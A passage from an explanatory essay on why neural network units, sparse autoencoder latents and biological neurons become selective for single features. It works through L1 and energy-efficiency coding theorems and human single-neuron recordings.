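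The aligned code can have the lower L1 cost even when features are almost never exactly zero. Two heavy-tailed features with Laplace distributions of scale 1 are practically never zero, yet their average L1 cost is 2 in the aligned code and 2.12 in the rotated code.

*A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) describes this contrast in terms of kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution's extremes contribute to its spread. A Laplace distribution has higher kurtosis than a Gaussian, and a uniform distribution has lower. The survey gives the mean brightness of an image as an example of a natural feature on the uniform side. Two independent features like that would fall under the first row of the table, where the mixed code has the lower L1 cost.

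Kurtosis is only a rough guide to which code has the lower L1 cost. The ±1 features have a kurtosis of 1/p, which is 2 at p = 0.5. That is below the Gaussian value of 3, yet the aligned code still has the lower L1 cost.

### Six factors and six categories

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on data of both kinds. In the first experiment, they drew six independent factors uniformly between 0 and 1 and applied a random rotation or reflection to produce six inputs. They then trained a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 units on 200,000 examples to output six random weighted sums of the factors. The range from 0 to 1 is not an important difference from the calculation, because the network's bias terms can centre the activations on zero.

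They measured selectivity with the mutual information ratio. For each active unit, this is the information its activity carries about the factor it is most informative about, divided by the sum of the information it carries about each factor. They then averaged the ratio over units and rescaled it so that 1 means every unit carries information about only one factor and 0 means every unit carries equal information about all of them. With six factors, a unit that is equally informative about two and uninformative about the rest contributes 0.4. Several units can share a factor without lowering the score, so the ratio does not measure localisation.

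Whittington and colleagues tried L1 penalties on activity at several strengths, and none produced selective units. An L1 penalty on the weights didn't produce them either. The same kind of network did learn selective units from these data when they combined nonnegative activity with L2 penalties on activity and weights, so the architecture does not explain the failures.

They explain the failure with the diamond, and say that maximal mixing is the best arrangement for these factors. Extending the calculation to more features also favours mixing. With uniform features between −1 and 1, the cost per unit is 0.5 in the aligned code, 0.471 when two units mix two features, and 0.467 when four units mix four features equally. As more features are mixed, each unit's activity gets closer to a Gaussian distribution and the cost per unit approaches 0.461, so most of the saving comes from mixing the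 first two.

The second experiment used six categories that never occurred together. Each was a single fixed vector of random numbers, so the training set had only six distinct examples. The network was an autoencoder with three hidden layers in its encoder, 10 units in its central layer and no hidden layers in its decoder. With an L1 penalty on the central layer, its units became selective for single categories. The only other variant in which this happened had the full set of nonnegativity, activity and weight constraints.

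This outcome also fits the calculation. If two categories never occur together, rotation adds 0.41 to the cost whenever either is present, and the saving of 0.59 that requires both never occurs. The aligned code therefore has the lower cost even if each category is present half the time.

The decoder also contributed to this result. It has no hidden layers, so it can't turn three units into six unrelated vectors, and the earlier code that put six features on three units would fail here. The network therefore had to keep most of the categories apart anyway. The experiment provides little evidence about networks with more flexible decoders.

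The scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable. A unit that responds only to cats also carries some information about cars, because an input in the cat category can't also be in the car category. If the ratio is calculated with each of six equally common categories as a separate present-or-absent factor, a perfectly selective unit scores only about 0.67.

The networks also differed in depth and task, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of the data. The calculation does, because it changes only the features. Whittington and colleagues report the first experiment under the heading "Sparsity does not promote disentanglement", where disentanglement means that each unit responds to one factor. The heading is right for uniform factors but too broad in general, and they acknowledge that a sparsity constraint could account for selectivity to categories. An L1 penalty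 can align units with features that are already sparse. It doesn't make dense features sparse, and for some dense features, mixing them lowers the penalty.

### Features that occur together

The calculation assumes that the presence of one feature says nothing about the other. Real features often break this assumption, and rarity is then not enough. For ±1 features in general, the aligned code is cheaper than the rotated code only if

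$$P(\text{both present})<0.71\times P(\text{exactly one present})$$

Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of pictures, and 0.8% of pictures contain both, so 0.4% contain exactly one. The average L1 cost is 0.020 for the aligned code and 0.017 for the rotated code, so the rotated code has the lower cost even though both features are very rare. In the rotated code, one unit responds mainly to a dog with a leash, and the other to the difference between the dog and leash features. Someone could reasonably call "dog with a leash" a feature in its own right, in which case the disagreement is partly about which features to count.

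Features can also occur independently but have strengths that depend on each other. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives an example with two features at right angles, each present with probability 0.67. When both are present, their strengths are nearly equal in size, with the same sign half the time and opposite signs the other half. The paper computes the L1 cost of all pairs of dictionary directions on 2,000 samples. The true directions were a local minimum, meaning that any small change raised the cost, but not the global minimum. For this distribution, the expected cost is about 10.7 in the aligned code and 10.6 after a 45-degree rotation. Because the strengths are nearly equal, the example behaves much like the ±1 features, but the probability above which the rotated code has the lower cost is about 0.65 instead of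 0.59.

### Directions that overlap

So far, the two features' directions in the input have been at right angles. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) covers directions that overlap, for features that have Gaussian strengths and are present independently with probability p. For two features with unit-length directions, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 cost if the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them is below 1 − p, and is not one if it is above. At p = 0.1, the directions can be as close as about 26 degrees, while at p = 0.5 they must be at least 60 degrees apart. Sparser features can therefore lie closer together without the L1 cost pulling the learned directions away from the true ones.

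All these cases have as many units as features. With three features and two units, no rotation can give every feature its own unit. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that research on disentanglement generally assumes no more features than dimensions, while dictionary learning assumes more. The two-feature result therefore doesn't show whether an SAE can recover features in superposition. Recovery requires further conditions on the dictionary and on how sparse the features are.

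### The cheapest code and the learned code

Comparing two costs shows which code is better, but training may not reach it. For ±1 features and a rotation of θ degrees, with θ between 0 and 45, the average L1 cost is

$$2p\,\big[\cos\theta+(1-p)\sin\theta\big]$$

For any p between 0 and 1, this cost rises to a peak and then falls as the code rotates from aligned to 45 degrees. At p = 0.5, it starts at 1.00, rises to 1.12 at 27 degrees and falls to 1.06 at 45 degrees. A learning rule that can only rotate the code, and always moves in the direction that lowers the cost, will settle at 45 degrees if it starts at 35, even though the aligned code has a lower cost.

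If the starting angle is random, such a rule reaches the aligned code 93% of the time at p = 0.1 and 59% of the time at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7, it reaches the aligned code 37% of the time, even though the 45-degree code has a lower L1 cost. Sparser features therefore lower the L1 cost of the aligned code relative to the 45-degree code and make the aligned code easier to reach. These percentages apply only to the two-unit example, because a real network can also stretch its code or use spare units, and noise in training can carry it over a small peak.

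Wang and colleagues found that sharpness can distinguish the true code from other local minima, even when another code has a lower L1 cost. They call a minimum sharp if the cost rises in proportion to the distance from it, as |x| does around zero, unlike x², which is flat at the bottom. They prove that if features are present independently and their strengths vary continuously, only the true code can be a sharp minimum. In their example with probability 0.67, the true code is sharp and the mixed code, which has a lower cost, is not.

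The ±1 features fall outside this theorem because two of them can cancel exactly. When a and b are equal, the second rotated unit is silent, and this gives the L1 cost a sharp minimum at the 45-degree code. Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, use a different objective. They fix each unit's summed absolute activity and minimise the volume spanned by the dictionary's directions. The true dictionary is then the global minimum, provided the features' activities are spread widely enough.

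## Theorems on nonnegative, energy-efficient codes

The units in the two-feature calculation could be positive or negative. Firing rates and SAE latents cannot be negative, and some theorists think that this restriction, rather than sparsity, explains why each neuron responds to one thing. In their account, a unit that mixes features needs a higher baseline to stay above zero, which uses more energy.

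Most of these theorems use an L2 cost on activity, which by itself is the same for every rotation of a code. Requiring activity to be nonnegative breaks this tie (*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, 2026). The theorems give conditions under which the lowest-cost nonnegative code has one feature per unit.

### A higher baseline for mixed units

Whittington and colleagues consider independent factors e₁, e₂ and so on, which are features that vary continuously. Each has mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The activity of unit j is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant:

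$$z_j=\sum_k M_{jk}\,e_k+b_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0$$

M_jk is the strength with which unit j responds to factor k, and b_j is the unit's bias, or baseline. The units' variances must add up to a fixed number C, because otherwise the L2 cost would be lowest when no unit was ever active. Theorem 1 identifies the codes with the lowest average L2 cost.

The average of a squared activity is its variance plus its squared mean. The factors average to zero, so the mean of unit j is just b_j, and the total cost is C plus the sum of the squared biases. To keep the unit nonnegative, the bias must offset the most negative value that the weighted sum can reach. Independent factors sometimes all take their worst values at once, so the smallest possible bias is

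$$b_j=a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$$

Squaring this sum produces a cross term for every pair of factors that share a unit. The total cost is

$$\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is the same for all codes. The second is zero only if no unit responds to more than one factor, so every code with the lowest cost is selective.

For example, if two factors e₁ and e₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, the aligned code has units e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1. Each has a variance of 1/3 and a squared baseline of 1, so the total cost is 2.67. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the variances unchanged but raises each baseline to 1.41, which doubles the squared baselines and raises the total cost to 4.67.

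The theorem doesn't require sparse factors. It doesn't guarantee that the code represents every factor, because a code whose variance all comes from one factor reaches the same minimum. It also doesn't guarantee localisation, because four copies of a unit at half strength have the same L2 cost as the original unit.

### An error in the second theorem

Theorem 2 closes the first of these gaps by requiring a linear readout of the code, Wz + b_x, to reproduce the data x = De exactly, where the columns of D are the factors' directions. These directions must be at right angles and equally long, which is approximately true of random directions when the data have many dimensions and there are few factors. The squared readout weights must add up to a fixed number K, which keeps activity from becoming too weak, because weaker activity would need larger weights. Under these conditions, the codes with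 the lowest L2 cost are selective and represent every factor.

The published version of this theorem was wrong. Its proof recovered the activities from the data by inverting the readout. But when there are more units than factors, some patterns of activity don't change the readout's output, and the proof left them out. Those patterns can vary nonlinearly with the factors, and a code can use them to stay nonnegative with less energy than a constant baseline requires.

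Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and Whittington and colleagues corrected the theorem by assuming that activity is linear in the factors, apart from the bias. They also required the readout weights to be fixed rather than just finite, because otherwise a code could always use less energy by shrinking its activity and enlarging the weights.

Their counterexample shows why linearity matters. Take two factors that are uniform between −1 and 1, and define the mixtures

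$$u=\frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The code has four units:

$$\max(u,0),\quad \max(-u,0),\quad \max(v,0),\quad \max(-v,0)$$

Each mixture has a rectified pair of units, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. All four units are mixed. Subtracting the second unit of each pair from the first recovers u and v, from which the readout recovers the factors. At most one unit in each pair is active, so the L2 cost is u² + v², which equals e₁² + e₂² and averages 2/3.

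The squared readout weights in this code add up to 4. The best linear code with the same total has units (e₁ + 1)/√2 and (e₂ + 1)/√2 and a cost of 4/3. The mixed code therefore has half the cost of the best selective code that the theorem covers.

Whittington and colleagues also prove that every nonnegative code with this readout total has an energy of at least 2/3. Their proof compares the responses to opposite inputs, e and −e. The readout can separate these inputs only if the two responses are far enough apart. For a given amount of energy, two nonnegative responses are farthest apart when they share no active units, as in rectified pairs.

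The counterexample shows that a mixed code can be optimal, but not that mixing is better than alignment. Rectified pairs for e₁ and e₂ would also cost 2/3 and have the same readout total. Each pair acts like a single unit that can take either sign, so rotations again tie under an L2 cost. A ReLU layer can compute such pairs directly, so the corrected theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks in general. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for nonlinear codes is empirical.

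Another of their theorems avoids this problem for categories that never occur together. A code for such categories is a list of activity patterns, one per category, so every possible code is linear in the category indicators. With a fixed readout total, the L2 cost is lowest when the patterns are at right angles and equally long. Two nonnegative patterns are at right angles only if no unit is active in both, so each unit responds to at most one category. The theorem assumes that the categories are equally common and that the vectors to be read out are also at right angles and equally long.

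### Range independence

Theorem 1 assumes independent factors, but its proof needs only a weaker assumption. The bias of a mixed unit is large because its factors can take their worst values together, which correlated factors can also do. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into an exact condition in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*.

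Compare a mixed unit w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b with two selective units, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the variances are the same for both options. The mixed unit then has the lower L2 cost exactly when

$$b^2<b_1^2+b_2^2$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and both factors range from −1 to 1. Each selective unit needs a bias of 1, so the right side is 2. If the factors sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, and the left side is 4. Suppose instead that all four corners of the square of possible values are cut off equally, so that the factors stay uncorrelated but their sum never falls below −1.2. The mixed unit then needs a bias of only 1.2, the left side drops to 1.44, and mixing uses less energy.

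The full theorem covers any number of factors and any correlations between them. It assumes exact reconstruction, more units than factors, and L2 costs on both activity and weights. Each factor has its mean subtracted and its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. With angle brackets for averages over the data, the best code is selective if and only if every nonzero set of weights w satisfies the following inequality, apart from those that involve only one factor:

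$$\Big(\min_{\text{data}}\sum_j w_js_j\Big)^2+\sum_{j\neq l}w_jw_l\langle s_js_l\rangle>\sum_j w_j^2\Big(\min_{\text{data}}s_j\Big)^2$$

If a set of weights violates the inequality, a unit with those weights can lower the cost, and the best code includes mixed units. The inequality doesn't include the strength of the weight cost, because mixing never lowers that cost here. If each factor's encoding has a fixed overall strength, the weight cost is lowest when the encodings are at right angles, as they are in a selective code.

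For two factors, the condition has a simple picture. Let m₁ and m₂ be the factors' lowest values and c their covariance. The data determine an ellipse:

$$y^\top F^{-1}y=1,\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}m_1^2&-c\\-c&m_2^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The convex hull of the data points is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. The best code is selective if the hull encloses the ellipse. For uncorrelated factors with lowest values of −1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The corners of the square are 1.41 from the centre, so the data can lose part of each corner without changing the best code. A mixed code uses less energy only when a cut passes through the circle.

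Dorrell and colleagues tested this with two datasets that differed by one point. With the point, the hull enclosed the ellipse, and numerical optimisation produced only selective units. Without it, part of the ellipse lay outside the hull, and the optimised code contained mixed units. They also generated many more datasets and measured how far the most mixed unit's weights were from the nearest factor axis. The inequalities correctly predicted which codes were selective, and larger violations generally came with more mixing. A standard measure of the statistical dependence between the factors did not predict selectivity.

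Range independence is a simpler condition that is sufficient for selectivity. It holds when factors can take their extreme values in every combination, however rarely some occur. In the earlier example, dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of pictures, and 0.8% contain both. If each is treated as either present or absent, the two features are strongly correlated, but all four combinations occur. The best linear, nonnegative code under an L2 cost therefore gives them separate units.

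The result changes if leashes never appear without dogs. One corner of the data is then missing, so "dog minus leash" is never negative and a unit for it needs no bias. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of pictures and leashes in 5%. Separate units for dogs and leashes have an average L2 cost of 0.15, while units for "dog minus leash" and "leash" have an average L2 cost of 0.10. The second code needs larger readout weights, but the inequality fails for these data, so the best code includes some mixing at any strength of the weight cost.

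Rare combinations matter less when the code doesn't have to reconstruct the data exactly. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of the four corners of a square, one of which has a probability of 1%. When the penalty on errors was high enough, the optimised code reproduced all four points and was selective. With a lower penalty, it reproduced the rare point inaccurately and mixed the factors. In the first dog and leash example, 0.2% of pictures contain a leash without a dog, so a network that is allowed small errors might reconstruct those pictures poorly and mix the two features.

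The condition also applies to signals that change over time. For example, cos t and cos 2t can never both be −1, because cos t is zero whenever cos 2t is −1. Dorrell and colleagues prove that linear recurrent networks with nonnegative, energy-efficient activity should mix two frequencies if one is a whole multiple of the other. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the signals come arbitrarily close to every combination of their extreme values, and the network should keep them in separate units. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, they prove separation only in limited cases, but their experiments also produced separate units.

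### The tie under an L1 cost

Dorrell and colleagues extend the range-independence result to penalties that raise each activity to a power p. When factors are range-independent, the biases add up, so a mixed unit's activity is at least the sum of the activities x and y of the two selective units that could replace it. If p is above 1 and x and y are both positive, (x + y)^p is greater than x^p + y^p, so splitting the unit saves energy. At p = 1 the two expressions are equal. So for L1, the proof shows only that selective codes use no more energy than mixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues note that some mixed codes might be equally good.

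The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the tie disappears when the factors have symmetric ranges. Let the factors be range-independent, and let factor k have mean zero and a range from −a_k to a_k. The mean activity of each unit is its bias, so the average L1 cost is the sum of the biases:

$$\sum_j b_j=\sum_j\sum_k a_k|M_{jk}|=\sum_k a_k\lVert m_k\rVert_1$$

Here m_k, column k of M, lists how strongly each unit encodes factor k. The cost is therefore a weighted sum of the columns' L1 norms. If a column's L2 norm is fixed, its L1 norm is smallest when only one entry is nonzero, meaning that one unit encodes the factor.

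The 45-degree code shows where the tie comes from. With factors that range from −1 to 1, the codes compare as follows:

| Code | Units | Encoding strengths | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2 | 0.71 for each factor in each unit | 2.83 |
| Split | 4 | 0.71 for one factor in each unit | 2.83 |
| Merged | 2 | 1 for one factor in each unit | 2.00 |

The proof compares the mixed code with the split code, which has the same cost. But the split code uses two units for each factor, and merging each pair into one unit of strength 1 lowers the L1 cost without changing the column's L2 length.

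The L2 cost on weights doesn't undo this saving. For columns of fixed length, it is lowest when the columns are at right angles, as they are in the merged code. Two factors can't share their only unit, because the readout could not separate them. For these factors and linear codes, an L1 cost on activity with an L2 cost on weights therefore gives each factor exactly one unit. The L2 activity cost gives a weaker result because it allows copies.

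A similar argument works for the rule that Bricken and colleagues used in their SAEs, which fixes the length of each decoder column at 1. Suppose the code reconstructs the data exactly and factor k has direction d_k. The decoder columns w_j must combine to give

$$d_k=\sum_j M_{jk}w_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert d_k\rVert_2\le\sum_j|M_{jk}|=\lVert m_k\rVert_1$$

The two sides are equal only if every unit that encodes factor k has a decoder column along the line of d_k. If no two factors have directions on the same line, a code with the lowest L1 penalty can't contain a mixed unit, even if the directions aren't at right angles. It can still contain copies of a unit, because copies don't change the total activity.

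These results apply to units that respond linearly over the whole range of the data. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so it doesn't meet this condition, and rectified pairs become possible again. For any value u,

$$\max(u,0)+\max(-u,0)=|u|$$

A rectified pair therefore has the same L1 cost as one signed unit, so the earlier calculation for signed units applies unchanged. The next table compares four codes for two factors that are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In each code, the squared readout weights add up to 4.

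| Code | L2 cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, aligned | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Linear, mixed | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Rectified pairs, aligned | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rectified pairs, mixed | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Both costs favour alignment among the linear codes, but among the rectified pairs, L2 favours neither alignment nor mixing, and L1 favours mixing by 6%. Using ReLU units to keep activity nonnegative is therefore not enough to align features with units.

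Linear codes are at a greater disadvantage when features are sparse. Suppose each feature is nonzero 10% of the time, when it is either +1 or −1. The aligned linear code still has an L1 cost of 1.41, because its baselines depend on the features' range and not on how often the features are nonzero. Aligned rectified pairs have an L1 cost of only 0.20. A ReLU layer with an L1 cost can therefore eliminate most of its activity by switching to rectified units. Alignment still has a lower L1 cost than mixing, as it did for signed units, but now because the features are sparse and not because of the baseline argument of Theorem 1.

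### Overlapping directions and unique units

The range condition assumes that the factors' directions in the data are at right angles. Dorrell and colleagues removed this assumption in *Convex Efficient Coding*. They describe a code by its similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the population's responses to each pair of inputs. Rotating a code changes what the individual units respond to but leaves this matrix unchanged.

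Many coding problems are convex when written in terms of the similarity matrix: the average of two permitted matrices is also permitted, and its objective value is no higher than the average of theirs. Any locally optimal matrix is therefore globally optimal. The general result requires at least as many units as data points.

They apply this to data x = As, where the columns of A are the factors' directions and can overlap, but none can be a weighted sum of the others. This rules out superposition. As before, the code is linear and nonnegative, with L2 costs on activity and weights. For this problem, having more units than factors is enough. The best code gives every factor at least one unit, with no mixed units, if and only if the factors satisfy a condition called tight scattering. It has two parts:

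- The convex hull of the data must enclose an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, whose shape depends on the overlaps between directions.
- The boundaries of the hull and the ellipse may touch only where the ellipse reaches furthest along a factor's axis.

When two factors' directions point partly the same way, the weight cost pushes the units' encodings of those factors to do the same. This can make the best code mix factors that it would otherwise separate, or keep them separate when the push counteracts a saving that mixing would bring. The strength of the weight cost also affects the shape of the ellipse, which it doesn't do when the directions are at right angles.

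Another theorem in the paper gives a condition under which every optimal network contains the same units, possibly in a different order. If the lowest cost determines the similarity matrix, the best codes can differ only by rotations and reflections of the units, and most of these would make some activity negative. If the units' responses are also different enough from one another, only reordering is possible. The formal condition again involves a hull and an ellipse, but in the simple case where each unit is the only active one on some input, any rotation or reflection other than a reordering produces a negative value.

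In the paper's example, two units have bell-shaped responses to position on a line. The units are unique when the bells are far enough apart. When the bells overlap too much, a rotation gives two differently tuned units that are still nonnegative and have the same similarity matrix. The paper also considers grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Model cells from two different grids are unique unless one grid's frequency is close to a whole multiple of the other's.

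Unique units can still be mixed. In the counterexample to Theorem 2, each of the four mixed units is active alone on some input, so no rotation of that code stays nonnegative. The aligned pairs have the same L2 cost, so the cost doesn't determine which code is used. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the two codes have different similarity matrices.

*Convex Efficient Coding* lists sparse autoencoders among its convex problems, but with a modified L1 cost. This cost sums each unit's activity over the dataset, squares that total, and then sums over units. It is 2 for two units with totals of 1 each, and 4 for a single unit with a total of 2. An ordinary L1 cost would be 2 in both cases. The convexity result also requires at least as many latents as data points, and the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained had far fewer. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary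 SAE training finds the best code, or that the best code is monosemantic.

### ON and OFF cells

Rectified pairs also occur in the retina, where ON cells respond to increases in a signal and OFF cells respond to decreases. Not every variable in the brain has both. Dorrell and colleagues work out when a pair is cheaper than a single cell type, using an L2 cost on activity and on readout weights. For a variable I that is never negative, the best code uses only ON cells if

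$$P(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}$$

A short argument leads to the same threshold. Let the ON cell respond to the amount by which I exceeds some level c, and the OFF cell to the amount by which I falls below c. At c = 0, the OFF cell is always silent. If A is the mean squared response of a cell before scaling, the best scaling gives a combined activity and weight cost proportional to √A. Raising c slightly above zero reduces the ON cell's cost in proportion to c⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩. It also makes the OFF cell fire whenever I is zero, which adds a cost in proportion to c√P(I = 0). Using both cells lowers the total cost only if the reduction is larger than the added cost, and squaring both gives the threshold.

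For example, suppose a variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whenever it isn't zero. ON cells alone are best if it is zero more than 43% of the time. This agrees with an earlier conjecture that sparsity determines whether a variable has both ON and OFF cells. Dorrell and colleagues use it to explain why dense retinal codes are split into ON and OFF channels while sparse cortical codes are not.

The threshold is simpler under an L1 cost if the readout weights have a fixed size. The total activity of the pair is then |I − c|, and its average is lowest when c is the median of I. If I is zero more than half the time, the median is zero and the OFF cell is unnecessary.

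Sparsity also affects whether an L2 penalty on activity favours selective units in a ReLU code. If two nonnegative features are sparse enough to need only ON units, the aligned code uses two units, and its squared readout weights total 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the sum of the features needs only one unit, but their difference can take either sign and needs an ON/OFF pair. The squared readout weights then total 3, while the L2 penalty on activity is unchanged. The aligned code therefore has the lower total penalty, even though the code is nonlinear. For dense factors that are symmetric around zero, both codes need two pairs, and their total penalties are still equal.

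## Recordings from neurons

Theorists work out the most energy-efficient code for a given list of features, but physiologists have to search for the features that drive a cell, using only the stimuli that fit into a recording session. Whether they call the cell monosemantic depends on which stimuli they try and how strong a response they require.

### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known candidates for single-feature detectors are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from this region in eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes there to find where their seizures began (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings.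 The researchers noted which pictures produced a response and later showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

The recordings yielded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons whose spikes could not be told apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. One neuron in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for each picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly any for the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The photographs, drawing and name have no visual pattern in common, so the feature seems to be the person. Of the 132 signals, 51 responded to different views of the same subject.

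Eight of the 51 signals responded to two subjects. These were 6 of the 21 signals from groups of neurons and 2 of the 30 from single neurons. Two selective neurons near the same electrode can look like one mixed unit, so the single-neuron rate is a better estimate of mixing. The patient's beliefs also matter. One signal rose for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient thought both buildings were the Sydney Opera House.

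Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not claim that each cell stands for one thing, partly because they found effective pictures so quickly. If a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things, and each cell responded to only one of them, a random set of 94 would include the right one for fewer than 1% of cells. Yet 13% of the signals responded, which is what we would expect if each cell responded to about 15 of the 10,000. The estimate of 15 is probably too high, because the researchers chose some pictures to suit the patient, and a signal from several neurons can respond when any one of them does.

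With few pictures, even a mixed cell is likely to look selective. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 signals from 17 patients while showing up to twelve pictures that had produced responses in an earlier session. Of the 339 signals that responded, 314 (93%) responded to exactly one picture. But if all 1,415 had responded to twelve pictures at random, at a rate that made 339 of them respond at least once, about 88% of the responders would still have responded to exactly one. The responses to names are better evidence. Of the 314, 86 also responded to the written name of whatever their picture showed, and Niediek and colleagues call only these 86 concept cells. They add that any of the unresponsive cells might have been a concept cell for something that was not shown.

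Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, tested each neuron with photographs of more people. Twelve patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons analysed, 155 distinguished between people, and 102 of these responded to more than one person (2.5 on average). For 42 of the 102, the people looked alike, as measured by a face-recognition network. Each of these 42 neurons may detect a single feature, a type of face that several celebrities share.

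Cao and colleagues also asked patients how closely they associated the celebrities with one another. Of 62 neurons that responded to several people, 19 responded to combinations that neither similar looks nor association explained, which makes them the best candidates for mixed units.

| | Subjects tested | Cells or groups | Responded to only one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | About 14 per session, in several views | 51 | 43 (84%) |
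| Niediek and colleagues | Up to 12 | 339 | 314 (93%) |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 | 155 | 53 (34%) |

The share is much lower in the study that tested the most subjects, but the three studies also defined a response differently. Cao and colleagues counted a neuron's response to a person only if it was at least two standard deviations above the neuron's average over all 50. If a neuron fired equally for more than ten of the 50 and stayed silent for the rest, none of its responses would count, so their method leaves out some broadly tuned cells. It probably also includes some false positives, because their first test had a 5% threshold, and about 79 of 1,577 neurons would pass it by chance even if none had a preference.

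Electrodes of this kind detect a neuron only when it fires, which biases the sample towards active cells. Cao and colleagues also excluded 505 of their 2,082 neurons because they fired fewer than 0.15 spikes per second, which is about the average rate that Lennie estimates the human cortex has enough energy to sustain. Recordings can therefore easily miss a cell that responds to one person in thousands, and so understate how many highly selective cells there are. However, a short list of stimuli makes the recorded cells look more selective than they are.

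Even when cells are selective, more than one may represent the same concept. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes each concept as the joint activity of an assembly of cells. A picture or a spoken name activates part of the assembly, which then activates the rest. An L1 cost on activity does not rule out several cells representing the same concept in this way.

### Cells tuned to one variable

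Some neurons are selective without being sparse. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier recordings from monkey temporal cortex included neurons whose firing rises and falls with a face's position along one axis, such as a change in shape. Such a neuron can respond to some degree to most faces. Higgins and colleagues (2021) matched single neurons in a face patch, an area that responds strongly to faces, to single latents of a disentangling model, which is designed to give each factor of variation its own latent.

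Feature sparsity does not explain this kind of selectivity well, because every face has some position on every axis. In the two-feature calculation, an L1 cost favoured aligned units for sparse or heavy-tailed features and mixed units for uniform ones. If energy does explain why these neurons align with features, the higher baseline that mixed units need is a more plausible reason than sparsity.

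The entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, contains some of the clearest cell types. As a rodent moves around, a grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. An object-vector cell fires at a particular distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. Whittington and colleagues describe the two as separate populations, one for the animal's position in the room and the other for its position relative to objects.

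Grid cells show that too few stimuli can also make a cell look mixed. A grid cell recorded at only five places might fire at two of them for no apparent reason. The lattice of places where it fires becomes visible only when the animal has covered much of the floor, and the cell's activity then makes sense as a function of one variable, position.

### Mixed cells and flexible readout

The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and following rules, is a standard example of an area with mixed cells. According to the account associated with Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who studied prefrontal neurons, mixing is useful because it lets later cells compute more from the same activity.

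Suppose a monkey has to respond when exactly one of two cues, A and B, is present, and each cue has its own neuron with an activity of 0 or 1. A later cell that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot signal when to respond. It must stay silent when neither cue is present, so its threshold cannot be below zero. If the input from A alone and the input from B alone each exceed the threshold, their sum does too, so the cell wrongly responds when both cues are present.

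Only nonlinear mixing lets a later cell compute something new. The linear 45-degree code from the earlier calculation does not, because any weighted sum of A + B and A − B is also a weighted sum of A and B. But if a third neuron fires only when both cues are present, the later cell can add A and B and subtract twice the third neuron's activity, which gives 1 for either cue alone and 0 for both.

The table compares the summed activity of three codes:

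| Cues present | One neuron per cue | One per cue, plus one for both | One neuron per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The last code has separate neurons for "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B". It supports the task, and its L1 cost is never higher than that of the code with one neuron per cue. All three neurons depend on both cues, so by that standard they are mixed. An L1 cost and the need for flexible readout can therefore favour the same mixed code. But this code needs a neuron for each combination of cues, and ten cues have 1,023 possible combinations. A later cell also needs two connections to read off A, instead of the single connection it needs when each cue has its own neuron.

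Dorrell and colleagues accept that flexible readout is probably important in the cerebellum, in the insect mushroom body and perhaps in parts of the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. They give two other reasons why a cell might look mixed. The first is that the variables rarely or never take their extreme values together, so mixing them saves energy even if no later cell needs a nonlinear function of them.

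The other is that the experimenter has not measured the variable that the cell encodes. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to keep track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit encoded one object. But when they analysed the units as if they knew about only two of the objects, the units that encoded the third appeared to respond to both of the others.

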